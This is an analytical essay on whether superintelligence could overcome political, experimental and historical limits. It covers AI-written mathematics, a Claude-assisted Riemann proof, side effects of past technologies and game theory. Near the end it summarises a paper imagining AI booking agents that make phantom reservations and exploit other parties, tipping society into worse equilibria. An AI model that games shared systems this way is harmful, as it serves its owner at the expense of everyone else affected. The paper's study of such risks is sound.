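The model includes machines and workers but not politicians. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama describes a talk in which an engineer at a leading AI company suggested that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good city water system looks like, and that the obstacles are political and social.

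Fukuyama says that a superintelligence might understand the obstacles to improving a water supply but would have no way of overcoming them. Residents don't want to pay more for their water, unionised workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners don't want the street outside dug up. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In many poor countries, armed "water mafias" buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices, and are ready to use violence against anyone who gets in their way.

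Apart from the gangs, most of these people are behaving reasonably. New pipes might benefit the city as a whole, but a worker who loses his job because of them bears far more than his share of the cost, and better engineering doesn't change that. A superintelligence could suggest compensating him, but somebody would still have to find the money, and he would have to believe he would be paid.

Fukuyama's conclusion is too strong, though, because people have sometimes overcome this sort of opposition without help from AI. In 1993 Phnom Penh's water authority was losing about 72 per cent of its water to leaks and theft. Under a new director, Ek Sonn Chan, it installed meters, raised prices and cut off customers who refused to pay, including powerful ones. By 2008 it was losing only about 6 per cent. Ek Sonn Chan needed to know things like who was stealing water and how to persuade people to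 accept higher prices, and a superintelligence with excellent social skills could presumably help with that. But he also needed foreign money, government support and a lot of courage, and the work took fifteen years.

Fukuyama also argues that economic growth of 10 per cent a year would soon exhaust land, water and energy. That assumes growth always uses up more materials, which is much less true of software or a better vaccine than of concrete. He makes a stronger point about product design, where designers try things, fail and try again. He doubts that any superintelligence could simulate real materials well enough to make this unnecessary. But carmakers already simulate crashes before testing real cars, so better simulation could at least reduce the number of failures.

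### Can intelligence find a way round?

Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but thinks it will increasingly find ways around all of them except the laws of physics. For example, biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals. Engineers could build the instruments needed to collect missing data. AI might also help improve the clinical trial system, or create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

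Mobile phones are an encouraging precedent. In many poor countries in the 1990s, people waited years for a state monopoly to install a telephone line. Mobile phones let them get service without anyone having to reform the monopoly first. Governments still had to license the new networks, so the technology made the political problem smaller without removing it. Cheap equipment for purifying water at home might weaken the water gangs in a similar way. But the gangs would still have a reason to stop people using it, and they could ask an AI for advice too. Even if a scheme cost them nothing, some residents might also oppose it because they wanted a different sort of city.

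Amodei's reply can hold in Kording and Marinescu's model only if the formula changes. For example, ρ could rise above zero, so that intelligence can replace physical work. Kording and Marinescu say that anyone who expects AI to keep raising output in the long run must believe either that intelligence and physical work are highly substitutable or that technology will gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones. Video calls have already replaced some business trips, but food has to be physical, and so does an operation for appendicitis.

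Intelligence could also raise P itself. The paper mostly leaves this out, because it treats intelligence as one input to production and holds the technology in both sectors constant. Yet many of the gains optimists hope for would come this way. When chemists learned to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, the same farmer could grow more food on the same field. In the illustration above, a discovery that doubled what workers and machines could physically produce would double P and raise the ceiling from 2 to 4.

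To keep raising it, a superintelligence would have to keep making such discoveries, and people or robots would have to build and install its inventions. Amodei says the key question is how fast all this happens, and in what order. If physical production takes decades to catch up, people alive today would live with saturation for much of their remaining lives. If a superintelligence can design robots that quickly build more robots, saturation might last only a few years.

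### What happens when programming gets faster

AI has already made some work much faster, so we can look at what still slows that work down. Kording and Marinescu cite studies in which generative AI raised productivity by 15 to 56 per cent on particular kinds of work. The highest figure comes from an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2023), who asked 95 programmers to write a small web server. Those with an AI assistant finished about 56 per cent faster. Cui and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 5,000 developers doing their ordinary jobs at three companies, and those with an assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks.

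Studies across all industries have found smaller effects. Kording and Marinescu report that Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time. In an American survey from late 2024, users reported saving 5.4 per cent, or 1.4 per cent averaged over users and non-users. These studies covered different people and tools, so the falling numbers don't form a single trend. The AI they studied was also much weaker than the systems of late 2026.

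Still, the gain would probably shrink as a study covers more of the job. Suppose a programmer spends 12 hours of a 36-hour week writing code, and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing colleagues' code and talking to users. If AI made writing code ten times as fast, the same work would take 25.2 hours, so the programmer could do 43 per cent more of it. Making it instantaneous would raise the gain only to 50 per cent. Faster coding would probably also produce more code for somebody to review.

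The shortage of reviewers looks at least partly temporary. AI can review code too, and automated tests catch many mistakes before anyone reads the code. But tests only check what somebody thought to test. A program can meet its specification and still be something customers don't want, and a company has to ask them or watch them use it to find that out. A company that let one AI system write, test and approve its code would also need some independent reason to trust the result.

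### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematics ought to suit a superintelligence better than almost any other subject, because a mathematician doesn't need a laboratory, patients or planning permission. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

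Checking the results took longer. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had to read the others to judge them. At one week per manuscript, a specialist working without holidays would need nearly 14 years to read all 722.

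Mistakes appeared within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised another 14. Those 17 are about 2 per cent of the 722, but the count includes only the faults OpenAI had found by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

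Experts also struggled to tell which results deserved their attention. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check in Lean. Some papers were very badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems in the collection but couldn't understand the solution. The colleague said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin.

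OpenAI could have made its October results easier to review. Its August 2026 release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, contained only ten results, each with a proof in Lean. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first in October as well. AI can also do much of the translation into Lean. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and 17 more to formalise and verify it. The shortage of people to check whether proofs are valid therefore looks temporary. Choosing which results matter may remain difficult for longer, because better AI will produce more results to choose from.

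### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, computers checked a proof much faster than mathematicians could understand it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean said it had full confidence in the proof.

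Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks a proof for gaps using basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. But a proof can pass this check and still be worthless if it proves a slightly different statement or assumes what it should prove. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Sutherland looked for both problems and found neither. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and another in about three.

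Understanding the proof has taken much longer. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The code had more than 175,000 files, and ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one contained comments. Volunteers found that the final argument needed just 6.6 per cent of the code, while the rest built the mathematical tools for it. When they tried to delete what the proof didn't use, they could remove only about 8 per cent, and the shorter version wouldn't compile.

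Then, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions they had produced with Claude. One had about 76,000 lines, and the other, which they designed to be easier to read, had about 300,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the shorter one the next day and found no errors.

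Rubinstein has also summarised the main argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, and others have written detailed accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the work on these, and by the end of November nobody had completed an independent human review. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no journal had published a complete account that people could read. Computers have verified the proof and nobody has documented a serious error, but it hasn't yet won acceptance in the traditional way. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

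Some of this delay should be temporary. AI shortened the code by more than 99 per cent in five days, and it may soon write much better explanations too. The institute could also change its rules. But people will still read at about the same speed, so if AI keeps producing long proofs, mathematicians will have to choose a few to understand and take the rest on trust. That matters more to mathematicians who hope a proof contains ideas they can use elsewhere than to someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true, unless AI can find uses for those ideas without the mathematicians.

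Alexandr Wang of Meta thinks the proof has implications far beyond mathematics. Business Today reports that he considers the hardest intellectual problems in nearly every major academic field easier than the Riemann hypothesis. He thinks all AI now needs to outperform the best humans everywhere is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the intelligence behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

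Even if Wang is right, experiments could take most of the time. A computer can check a proof in minutes because mathematics has complete and explicit rules. Nobody has a similar program for checking that a drug prevents Alzheimer's, so doctors have to give it to people who are still healthy, then wait several years to see how many become ill.

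## Has solving problems in the past left people with fewer of them?

Slow trials and scarce data affect how soon a superintelligence could solve a problem, not whether people would be better off afterwards. People have been inventing remedies for hunger, cold and disease for thousands of years, so we have a long record to consult on the second question. Many of these remedies worked, and some caused serious new problems.

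### Side effects nobody thought of

In The Guardian's *Why does technology create new problems for each one it solves?* (2025), the physicist Mark Buchanan attributes these new problems to simple models, an explanation he borrows from the anthropologist Sander van der Leeuw. People base a solution on a simplified picture of the part of the world that seems relevant. The solution often works, but it also affects things the picture left out. For example, people invented better fishing gear to eat more fish, then found that they had wiped out fish populations. The chemicals that manufacturers used to make pans non-stick have since spread almost everywhere.

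Buchanan says technology always creates new problems, and calls this something like a law of nature. That is probably too strong, and certainly hard to check. Spectacles, for example, must have caused some problems since the thirteenth century, but not many. His explanation is more useful than his law, because it suggests the worst side effects will come from inventions that last a long time and affect parts of the world their inventors had no reason to study.

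### People change what they do

Someone can understand a machine perfectly and still be wrong about how people will respond to it. The historian Edward Tenner coined the term "revenge effect" for technology that backfires. Farnam Street's *When Technology Takes Revenge*, a summary of his book on the subject, explains that a side effect is a drawback that comes with a benefit, while a revenge effect reverses the benefit for at least some users. Suppose a safety rule requires airlines to give babies their own seats, and parents have to pay for them. Some families will drive instead, and since driving is more dangerous, more children could die.

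Nearly any useful device could be said to have a revenge effect, though, if it only has to reverse the benefit for some users. Smoke alarms, for example, cause a small number of cancers each year but save many more lives. Finding a revenge effect therefore doesn't show that people would be better off without the device.

Economists call a similar response in energy use the rebound effect. When a machine needs less energy, running it costs less, so people run it more. The rebound is the share of the expected energy saving that this extra use cancels. If a car needs half as much fuel per mile and the rebound is 20 per cent, the actual saving is 40 per cent instead of 50. Steve Sorrell and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2009 and concluded that the direct rebound for household uses in rich countries is generally below 30 per cent.

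Over longer periods, the rebound can exceed 100 per cent. The economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that British lighting became about a thousand times more efficient between 1800 and 2000, while the average person's use of light rose about 6,500 times. Lighting therefore took more than six times as much energy per person in 2000 as in 1800. People benefited from being able to see after sunset, but the better lamps did not save energy.

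### The rising cost of complexity

Solutions can also become a burden simply by accumulating, as the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006). He starts from the idea that a society never runs out of problems. It usually deals with a new one by becoming more complex, adding specialists, officials, rules or machines. Each addition requires a continuing supply of labour, money or energy. People sensibly try the least demanding solutions first, so later ones tend to achieve less with the same resources. Every step looks reasonable and manageable at the time, but over generations the burden grows until the society uses so much to maintain itself that it has too little left for the next emergency.

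Tainter's main example is Rome. Conquest was profitable at first, because the Romans seized wealth that other people had accumulated, but then they had to govern and defend each province for centuries out of its yearly harvests. In AD 64, short of money, Nero reduced the silver in the main coin from 98 to 93 per cent. Later emperors reduced it further, and after two centuries the currency was worthless. After the empire nearly fell apart in the third century, its rulers doubled the army and enlarged the government. To pay for this, they raised taxes so much that peasants abandoned their land. The western empire ended in 476, when troops it could no longer pay overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

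He finds falling returns in modern societies too. He says the basic research that led to penicillin cost no more than $20,000, while the diseases that remain are harder and more expensive to cure. He also divides American life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health care and finds the result fell by nearly 60 per cent between 1930 and 1982.

That last measure exaggerates the decline. If life expectancy rises from 60 to 75 while health spending rises from 4 to 10 per cent of income, the index drops from 15 to 7.5, though people live 15 years longer. Life expectancy can't keep doubling, so the index will fall whenever a country spends a much larger share of its income on health. It also doesn't count benefits such as a new hip that lets someone walk without pain.

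The obvious objection to the Roman example is that Rome lacked industrial technology such as steam engines. Lindsey (2023), in *The possible relevance of Joseph Tainter*, notes that an ancient empire could get much more energy only by taking more territory, whereas industrial societies found fossil fuels and have kept inventing. Each new source of energy postpones diminishing returns to complexity. Lindsey also thinks these returns are too abstract to measure rigorously. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* adds that science differs from farming or mining because a discovery sometimes opens a new field full of easy discoveries.

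Falling returns can reverse, judging by the energy figures. According to the review, Tainter found that a dollar invested in energy production bought 18 per cent less energy in 1976 than in 1960. But the International Renewable Energy Agency found that the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023.

Tainter accepts much of the objection. He says European states escaped Rome's fate by finding resources overseas and then fossil fuels, and that they were partly lucky these existed. Grid Insight's *collapse researcher calls for new energy sources* (2009) quotes him as saying that abundant energy might not reverse the falling returns, but would make the extra complexity easier to support. In *Energy, complexity, and sustainability* (Tainter, 2011), he argues that societies usually become more complex in response to problems, and then need more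 energy to support that complexity. On that view, each new energy source only delays the problem, but the delay is still valuable, and in Europe it has lasted several centuries.

Societies can also simplify, though they rarely do. After losing its richest provinces in the seventh century, the Byzantine Empire cut its administration and gave its soldiers land in place of most of their pay. It recovered, and after 840 it nearly doubled in size. The drawback was a period in which few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic.

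A superintelligence might do more than coal did to make complexity affordable, because much of the cost of complexity is paying specialists and administrators. If machines did that work for almost nothing, a society could afford far more complexity. By the logic of the rebound effect, it would probably also become far more complex, and people might depend on arrangements that only the machines understood.

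### Antibiotics and resistance

To judge whether a solution was worth having, we have to compare what people gained from it with what they lost. None of these mechanisms shows which was greater.

Antibiotics made infections much less deadly. *The future of antibiotics* estimates conservatively that they cut the risk of dying by 25 percentage points for pneumonia caught outside hospital, and by 75 points for endocarditis, an infection of the heart. According to *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, sulfa drugs, which came just before penicillin, reduced maternal deaths in the United States by 24 to 36 per cent between 1937 and 1943. But the drugs added only 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy. Infections caused about a third of American and British deaths in 1901 and about 5 per cent in 1990. *Small-Molecule Antibiotic Drug Development* notes that better sanitation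 and living standards were also very important to this decline.

Bacteria began to adapt to antibiotics almost at once. *Vaccine Evolution and Its Application to Fight Modern Threats* dates the first documented case of penicillin-resistant *E. coli* to 1940. By the late 1960s, more than 80 per cent of strains of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and blood infections, were resistant too. Mishra (2025) reports in *Antibiotic resistance surges globally, UN health agency warns* that one in six bacterial infections resisted standard antibiotics in 2023. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40 per cent of the bacteria-drug combinations that the World Health Organization tracks.

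Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* that 4.71 million people died with resistant infections in 2021, and that 1.14 million of them would have survived if the same infections had responded to the drugs. They forecast that deaths caused by resistance will rise from that 1.14 million to 1.91 million a year by 2050.

But the 1.14 million figure comes from comparing the real world with one where antibiotics always work, not one that never had them. In 1930, a patient with the same infection would have had no effective drug. Resistance is therefore mostly a partial loss of a benefit, which is less bad than a new disease. It could still leave people worse off in one respect, because surgeons and cancer doctors now offer treatments that would be much more dangerous without working antibiotics.

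People also know how to prevent many of these deaths. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care and access to suitable antibiotics could avert 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, about eight times as many as new drugs against one important group of resistant bacteria could. *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (The Straits Times, November 2026) reported that nearly nine in ten countries had a plan for tackling resistance, but only 42 had funded, carried out and monitored theirs.

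### Fertiliser and nitrogen pollution

Plants need nitrogen, and before the twentieth century farmers got most of it from manure, crops such as beans, and a few natural deposits. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch then developed a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that fertiliser made this way fed about 48 per cent of the world's people. The same share of today's population would be nearly 4 billion people.

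Erisman and colleagues found that people consumed in food only 17 million of the about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen that this process supplied to agriculture in 2005. Much of the rest washes into rivers, where it feeds algae that use up the water's oxygen when they die and rot. In 2018 Denise Breitburg and colleagues counted more than 500 coastal sites with very little oxygen, fewer than 10 per cent of which were known before 1950. Soil microbes also turn some of the nitrogen into nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that causes about 270 times as much warming over a century as the same mass of carbon dioxide.

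Hardly anybody would give up synthetic fertiliser to restore the rivers, because it feeds half the world. So many people now depend on it that it could no longer be given up quickly. When Sri Lanka banned it in 2021, harvests fell so sharply that the government lifted most of the ban within months.

Farmers can waste less nitrogen. Zhenling Cui and colleagues worked with nearly 21 million Chinese smallholders between 2005 and 2015, and reported that yields rose by about 11 per cent while nitrogen use fell by 15 to 18 per cent. The campaign needed more than a thousand researchers and about 65,000 local advisers, which is the kind of added complexity Tainter describes. An AI adviser on every farmer's phone might do some of that work much more cheaply.

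### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Refrigerators in the 1920s contained gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. Thomas Midgley and other American chemists replaced these gases with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which don't burn and are barely toxic. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light.

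The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, more than 40 years after the invention. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed a treaty to restrict CFCs. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty and its later amendments will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

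Manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well. Some of the newest replacements break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which lasts a very long time in water, and scientists disagree about how much harm it does. Refrigerants have caused one problem after another, much as Deutsch would expect. But each problem so far looks less serious than the one before, and people have been able to keep using refrigerators throughout.

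### Nuclear physics and nuclear weapons

Physicists studied the atomic nucleus mainly because they wanted to understand it. Once they knew how to split it, both bombs and power stations became possible, and bombs were built first. Nuclear weapons were therefore not a side effect of solving another problem.

Nuclear power supplies about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, and doctors use radioactive materials to find and treat cancer. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels.

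The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. So far, nuclear physics has saved many more lives than its weapons have taken. But the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025, down from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people, because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other scientists dispute how much smoke there would be, but even a tenth of those deaths would far exceed the number of lives nuclear physics has saved.

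Some historians think fear of nuclear weapons prevented a third world war, which would count as a benefit. Luck may have helped too. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm.

### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. Vaccination campaigns ended it, with the last natural case in Somalia in 1977, and created few new problems. Two laboratories still keep the virus, and somebody might steal or recreate it. The vaccine also gave some protection against mpox, a related but usually milder disease, which has spread more since routine vaccination stopped.

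The smallpox virus had weaknesses that most problems lack. It infected only humans, so it couldn't persist in other animals, and nearly everyone who caught it had an unmistakable rash. It never evolved resistance to the vaccine. Once it was gone, people could stop vaccinating, so the solution didn't need maintaining. *Vaccines Against Antimicrobial Resistance* lists 16 major diseases that vaccines have helped control, and smallpox is the only one it describes as completely eradicated.

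### How people have fared overall

Long-run statistics partly avoid the problem of choosing examples. Historians estimate that in 1800 more than 40 per cent of the world's children died before the age of five. By 2023 the share was 3.7 per cent, according to the United Nations. Global life expectancy has risen from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73. According to the World Bank, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to roughly 800 million in 2025, although the world's population grew by nearly 3 billion.

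Life expectancy is a particularly useful measure here because it reflects many of the harms that solutions cause as well as their benefits. If a factory makes medicines and its smoke kills people nearby, life expectancy reflects both effects. It has risen by about 40 years despite car crashes, air pollution and two world wars. But it leaves out harm to animals and harm that hasn't happened yet.

Progress also depends on continued effort. The Gates Foundation projected that child deaths rose in 2025, for the first time this century, after rich countries cut health aid.

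Kevin Kelly, the critic of "thinkism", has a theory that would explain how life can improve while new problems keep appearing. In *The Technium*, Kelly (2014) says that each new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves, and that past technology caused most of today's problems. But each new technology also gives people a choice they didn't have before. Someone with the first stone hammer could kill a neighbour or build a house, and Kelly counts having that choice as a good in itself. He thinks this tips the balance very slightly towards good, and that the small gains compound.

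Kelly uses the word "protopia" for a world that gets slightly better each year without ever becoming perfect. If it improved by 1 per cent a year, it would be about 2.7 times as good after a century. In a later interview, he allows that such a world may have as many problems as before, or more, but this doesn't bother him because he regards problems as opportunities.

The 1 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure how good the world is. Kelly is also too quick to treat every extra choice as a benefit, because the person who gets to choose may not be the person who suffers, as with the neighbour, who gained nothing from the hammer. Kelly's better evidence is that people keep moving from villages to cities, and few go back to living as their ancestors did. They know about the crowds and the rent, and mostly prefer city life even so. But their choice isn't much evidence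 about dangers that nobody can move away from, such as nuclear war.

### What the record supports

On average, solving problems has left people much better off. No one can say whether it has also left them with fewer problems, because nobody has counted them. The cases above can't settle it either, because critics and admirers of technology tend to cite extreme cases, such as CFCs or the eradication of smallpox, and few write about inventions that worked well and caused a little trouble.

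The record gives optimists good reason to reject the idea that each solution brings an equally bad new problem. If that were generally true, people would not be living more than twice as long as they once did. Antibiotics, fertiliser and refrigerants each created a problem that was smaller than the one it solved and that people could do something about.

In 1900 nobody could have killed billions of people in an afternoon, but now a few governments might be able to. Average living conditions can improve for decades while this danger grows, because the risk of a war doesn't lower life expectancy unless the war happens. Suppose conditions improve by 1 per cent a year, but there is also a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a war that destroys civilisation. The chance of such a war within a century would be about 10 per cent, even if average conditions had improved every year before it.

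Past survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if such a war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to consult the record. Complexity may also add to the danger. Lindsey reports Tainter's view that a country can no longer collapse alone, because its neighbours would step in, so any future collapse would be worldwide. Lindsey isn't sure, and thinks some regions could collapse while others survived.

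### Would a superintelligence repeat the pattern?

Bostrom warns against using the history of other breakthroughs to predict how superintelligence will emerge, because it would be an agent with its own plans and not just another tool. For the same reason, its effects are hard to predict from history. This is equally a problem for pessimists who expect another solution that causes a new problem, as CFCs did, and for optimists who expect life expectancy to keep rising.

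One reason for hope is that a superintelligence would be much better than any human inventor at modelling the effects of an invention. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, 11 years before anyone reported the hole. A superintelligence in 1930 might have predicted this before the first CFC refrigerator went on sale. Some mistakes can be foreseen with much simpler modelling. Buchanan's article in The Guardian mentions Marc Andreessen's hope that everyone on Earth might one day use 1,000 times as much energy as people in rich countries use now. Buchanan says basic physics shows that this would warm the planet about 30 times faster than at present and kill everyone within a few years.

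But people foresaw some of the problems in this history, and better foresight helps only if someone is willing and able to act on it. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and soon tried to keep the idea secret, because he saw that it might lead to bombs. People went ahead anyway, either because the benefits were immediate or because they feared that somebody else would go first.

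A superintelligence would also keep changing the world it had to predict. If it invented 1,000 new substances, there would be 499,500 pairs that might react in soil or in someone's liver. With 10,000, there would be nearly 50 million. Most pairs would never meet, and the superintelligence could rule out many others by simulation. But its ability to foresee trouble would have to grow faster than its ability to invent things, and its models could still leave something out. Even after Molina and Rowland's warning, the size of the Antarctic ozone hole surprised scientists, because their models had omitted reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds. People and other machines would also respond to whatever the superintelligence did, making prediction harder still.

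A careful superintelligence could allow for its own ignorance by preferring chemicals that break down quickly, trying new things in one place first, and avoiding anything that people couldn't undo. All of this takes time, and a rapid burst of progress would leave little of it. People had used CFCs for more than 40 years before anyone explained what they did to the ozone layer. If a superintelligence produced a century's worth of inventions in ten years, billions of people might be relying on all of them before the first slow side effect appeared.

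## Do more intelligent agents reach better outcomes together?

A superintelligence would share the world with people and machines that had their own plans. Game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do, suggests that cleverer parties sometimes find better deals and fewer reasons to fight, but that expecting them to do so is sometimes badly mistaken.

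### A shortcut that slows everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that opening a new road can make every journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. On the route through B, the wide road comes first and the narrow one second. Drivers split evenly between the routes, because if one were faster, some would switch to it. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so everyone's journey takes 65 minutes.

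Now the council opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, the narrow road from Start to A takes only 40 minutes, so it is always faster than the wide road out of Start. The narrow road from B to End is faster than the other wide road for the same reason. Every driver therefore takes both narrow roads and the shortcut, and the journey takes 80 minutes, while going back to an old route would take 85.

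None of the drivers has made a mistake, and a superintelligent navigator in each car would also recommend the shortcut. The drivers could agree to ignore it, but then any driver could break the agreement and arrive in 40 minutes instead of 65.

The shortcut slows drivers down only at certain traffic levels. With fewer than 3,000 drivers, it would make everyone's journey quicker. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that when delays rise in a straight line with traffic, selfish driving can make the average journey at most a third longer than it needs to be. Other social dilemmas, such as arms races, have no such guaranteed limit.

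### When the future keeps people honest

Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly can punish one another, which drivers on a busy road can't do much. Suppose two traders exchange sealed parcels. If both send the goods, each gains 3. If both send empty boxes, each gains 1. If only one sends the goods, that trader gains nothing and the other gains 5. If they trade only once, each gains more by cheating, whatever the other does, so two clever traders both cheat and gain 1 each.

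If they expect to keep trading, each can adopt the rule of being honest until the other cheats, and then cheating for ever. Let δ be the weight a trader gives to the next deal compared with this one. It combines patience with the chance that there will be a next deal. Staying honest is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

and cheating now is worth 5 today and 1 in every later deal, or

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

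Honesty pays at least as well when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ must be at least 0.5.

A superintelligence could help sustain cooperation, since it might plan further ahead and catch cheats sooner. But it might also make cheating more rewarding. If a successful cheat gained 100 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 97/99, or about 0.98. A government that expected a permanent military lead from breaking an AI treaty would face roughly that incentive, and if the lead let it disarm its rivals, nobody could punish it afterwards.

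Even patient traders may never become honest. If each expects the other to cheat, cheating is still the best reply, and the two can keep getting 1 each indefinitely. The game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and intelligence alone doesn't determine which one the players reach.

### An optimiser that defeats itself

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the usual way of building AI makes bad equilibria more likely. They call this approach solipsistic because developers train and test a system as if it were the only agent in the world. Developers assume that the world will keep behaving as it did in the training data, that it won't react to the system, and that other people are part of the environment, to be predicted and exploited.

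They imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI booking services have learned to make phantom reservations so that their own users always get a table. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while fully booked restaurants have empty tables, even though each system has done exactly what its owner asked.

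Their argument starts from the claim that people, institutions and other algorithms adapt to any capable system once it is in use. Regular users of satellite navigation become worse at forming mental maps, and universities have changed their rules in response to AI-written essays. On an electricity grid, thousands of automated devices may all switch on when the price falls and off again when it rises, which makes the peaks worse.

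Next, they argue that these reactions can punish a system for being good at its job. Suppose a shop's pricing program discovers that people will pay almost anything for an umbrella in the rain. Doubling the price might bring in an extra £300 a week if customers carried on as before, but cost the shop £400 as they learned to bring their own. More generally, let J be how well the system does in use, θ how hard it exploits patterns in past data, and πⱼ the behaviour of each other party j. Then

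dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + Σⱼ (∂J/∂πⱼ)(dπⱼ/dθ)

The first term on the right is the gain if nobody reacts, and the sum is the effect of everyone's reactions. If the reactions do enough harm, the total is negative, and the system does worse in the world while its scores on historical data keep improving. Trivedi and colleagues call this property self-undermining.

Finally, they argue that a powerful system can push a society from one equilibrium into a worse one. Small details, such as when a company releases a product and to how many people, may determine which equilibrium the society reaches. Habits and infrastructure then form around the new equilibrium, so withdrawing or correcting the system may not restore the old one. This could happen even if the system is aligned and none of its individual actions is wrong.

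The proof of the self-undermining step shows only that a system undermines itself when other people's reactions are strong and hurt the system. It doesn't show how often reactions are like that. Some are helpful, as when drivers take more care because an insurer is monitoring them. Trivedi and colleagues ran no experiments, and use examples to support their argument that a superintelligence would probably tip society into a worse state.

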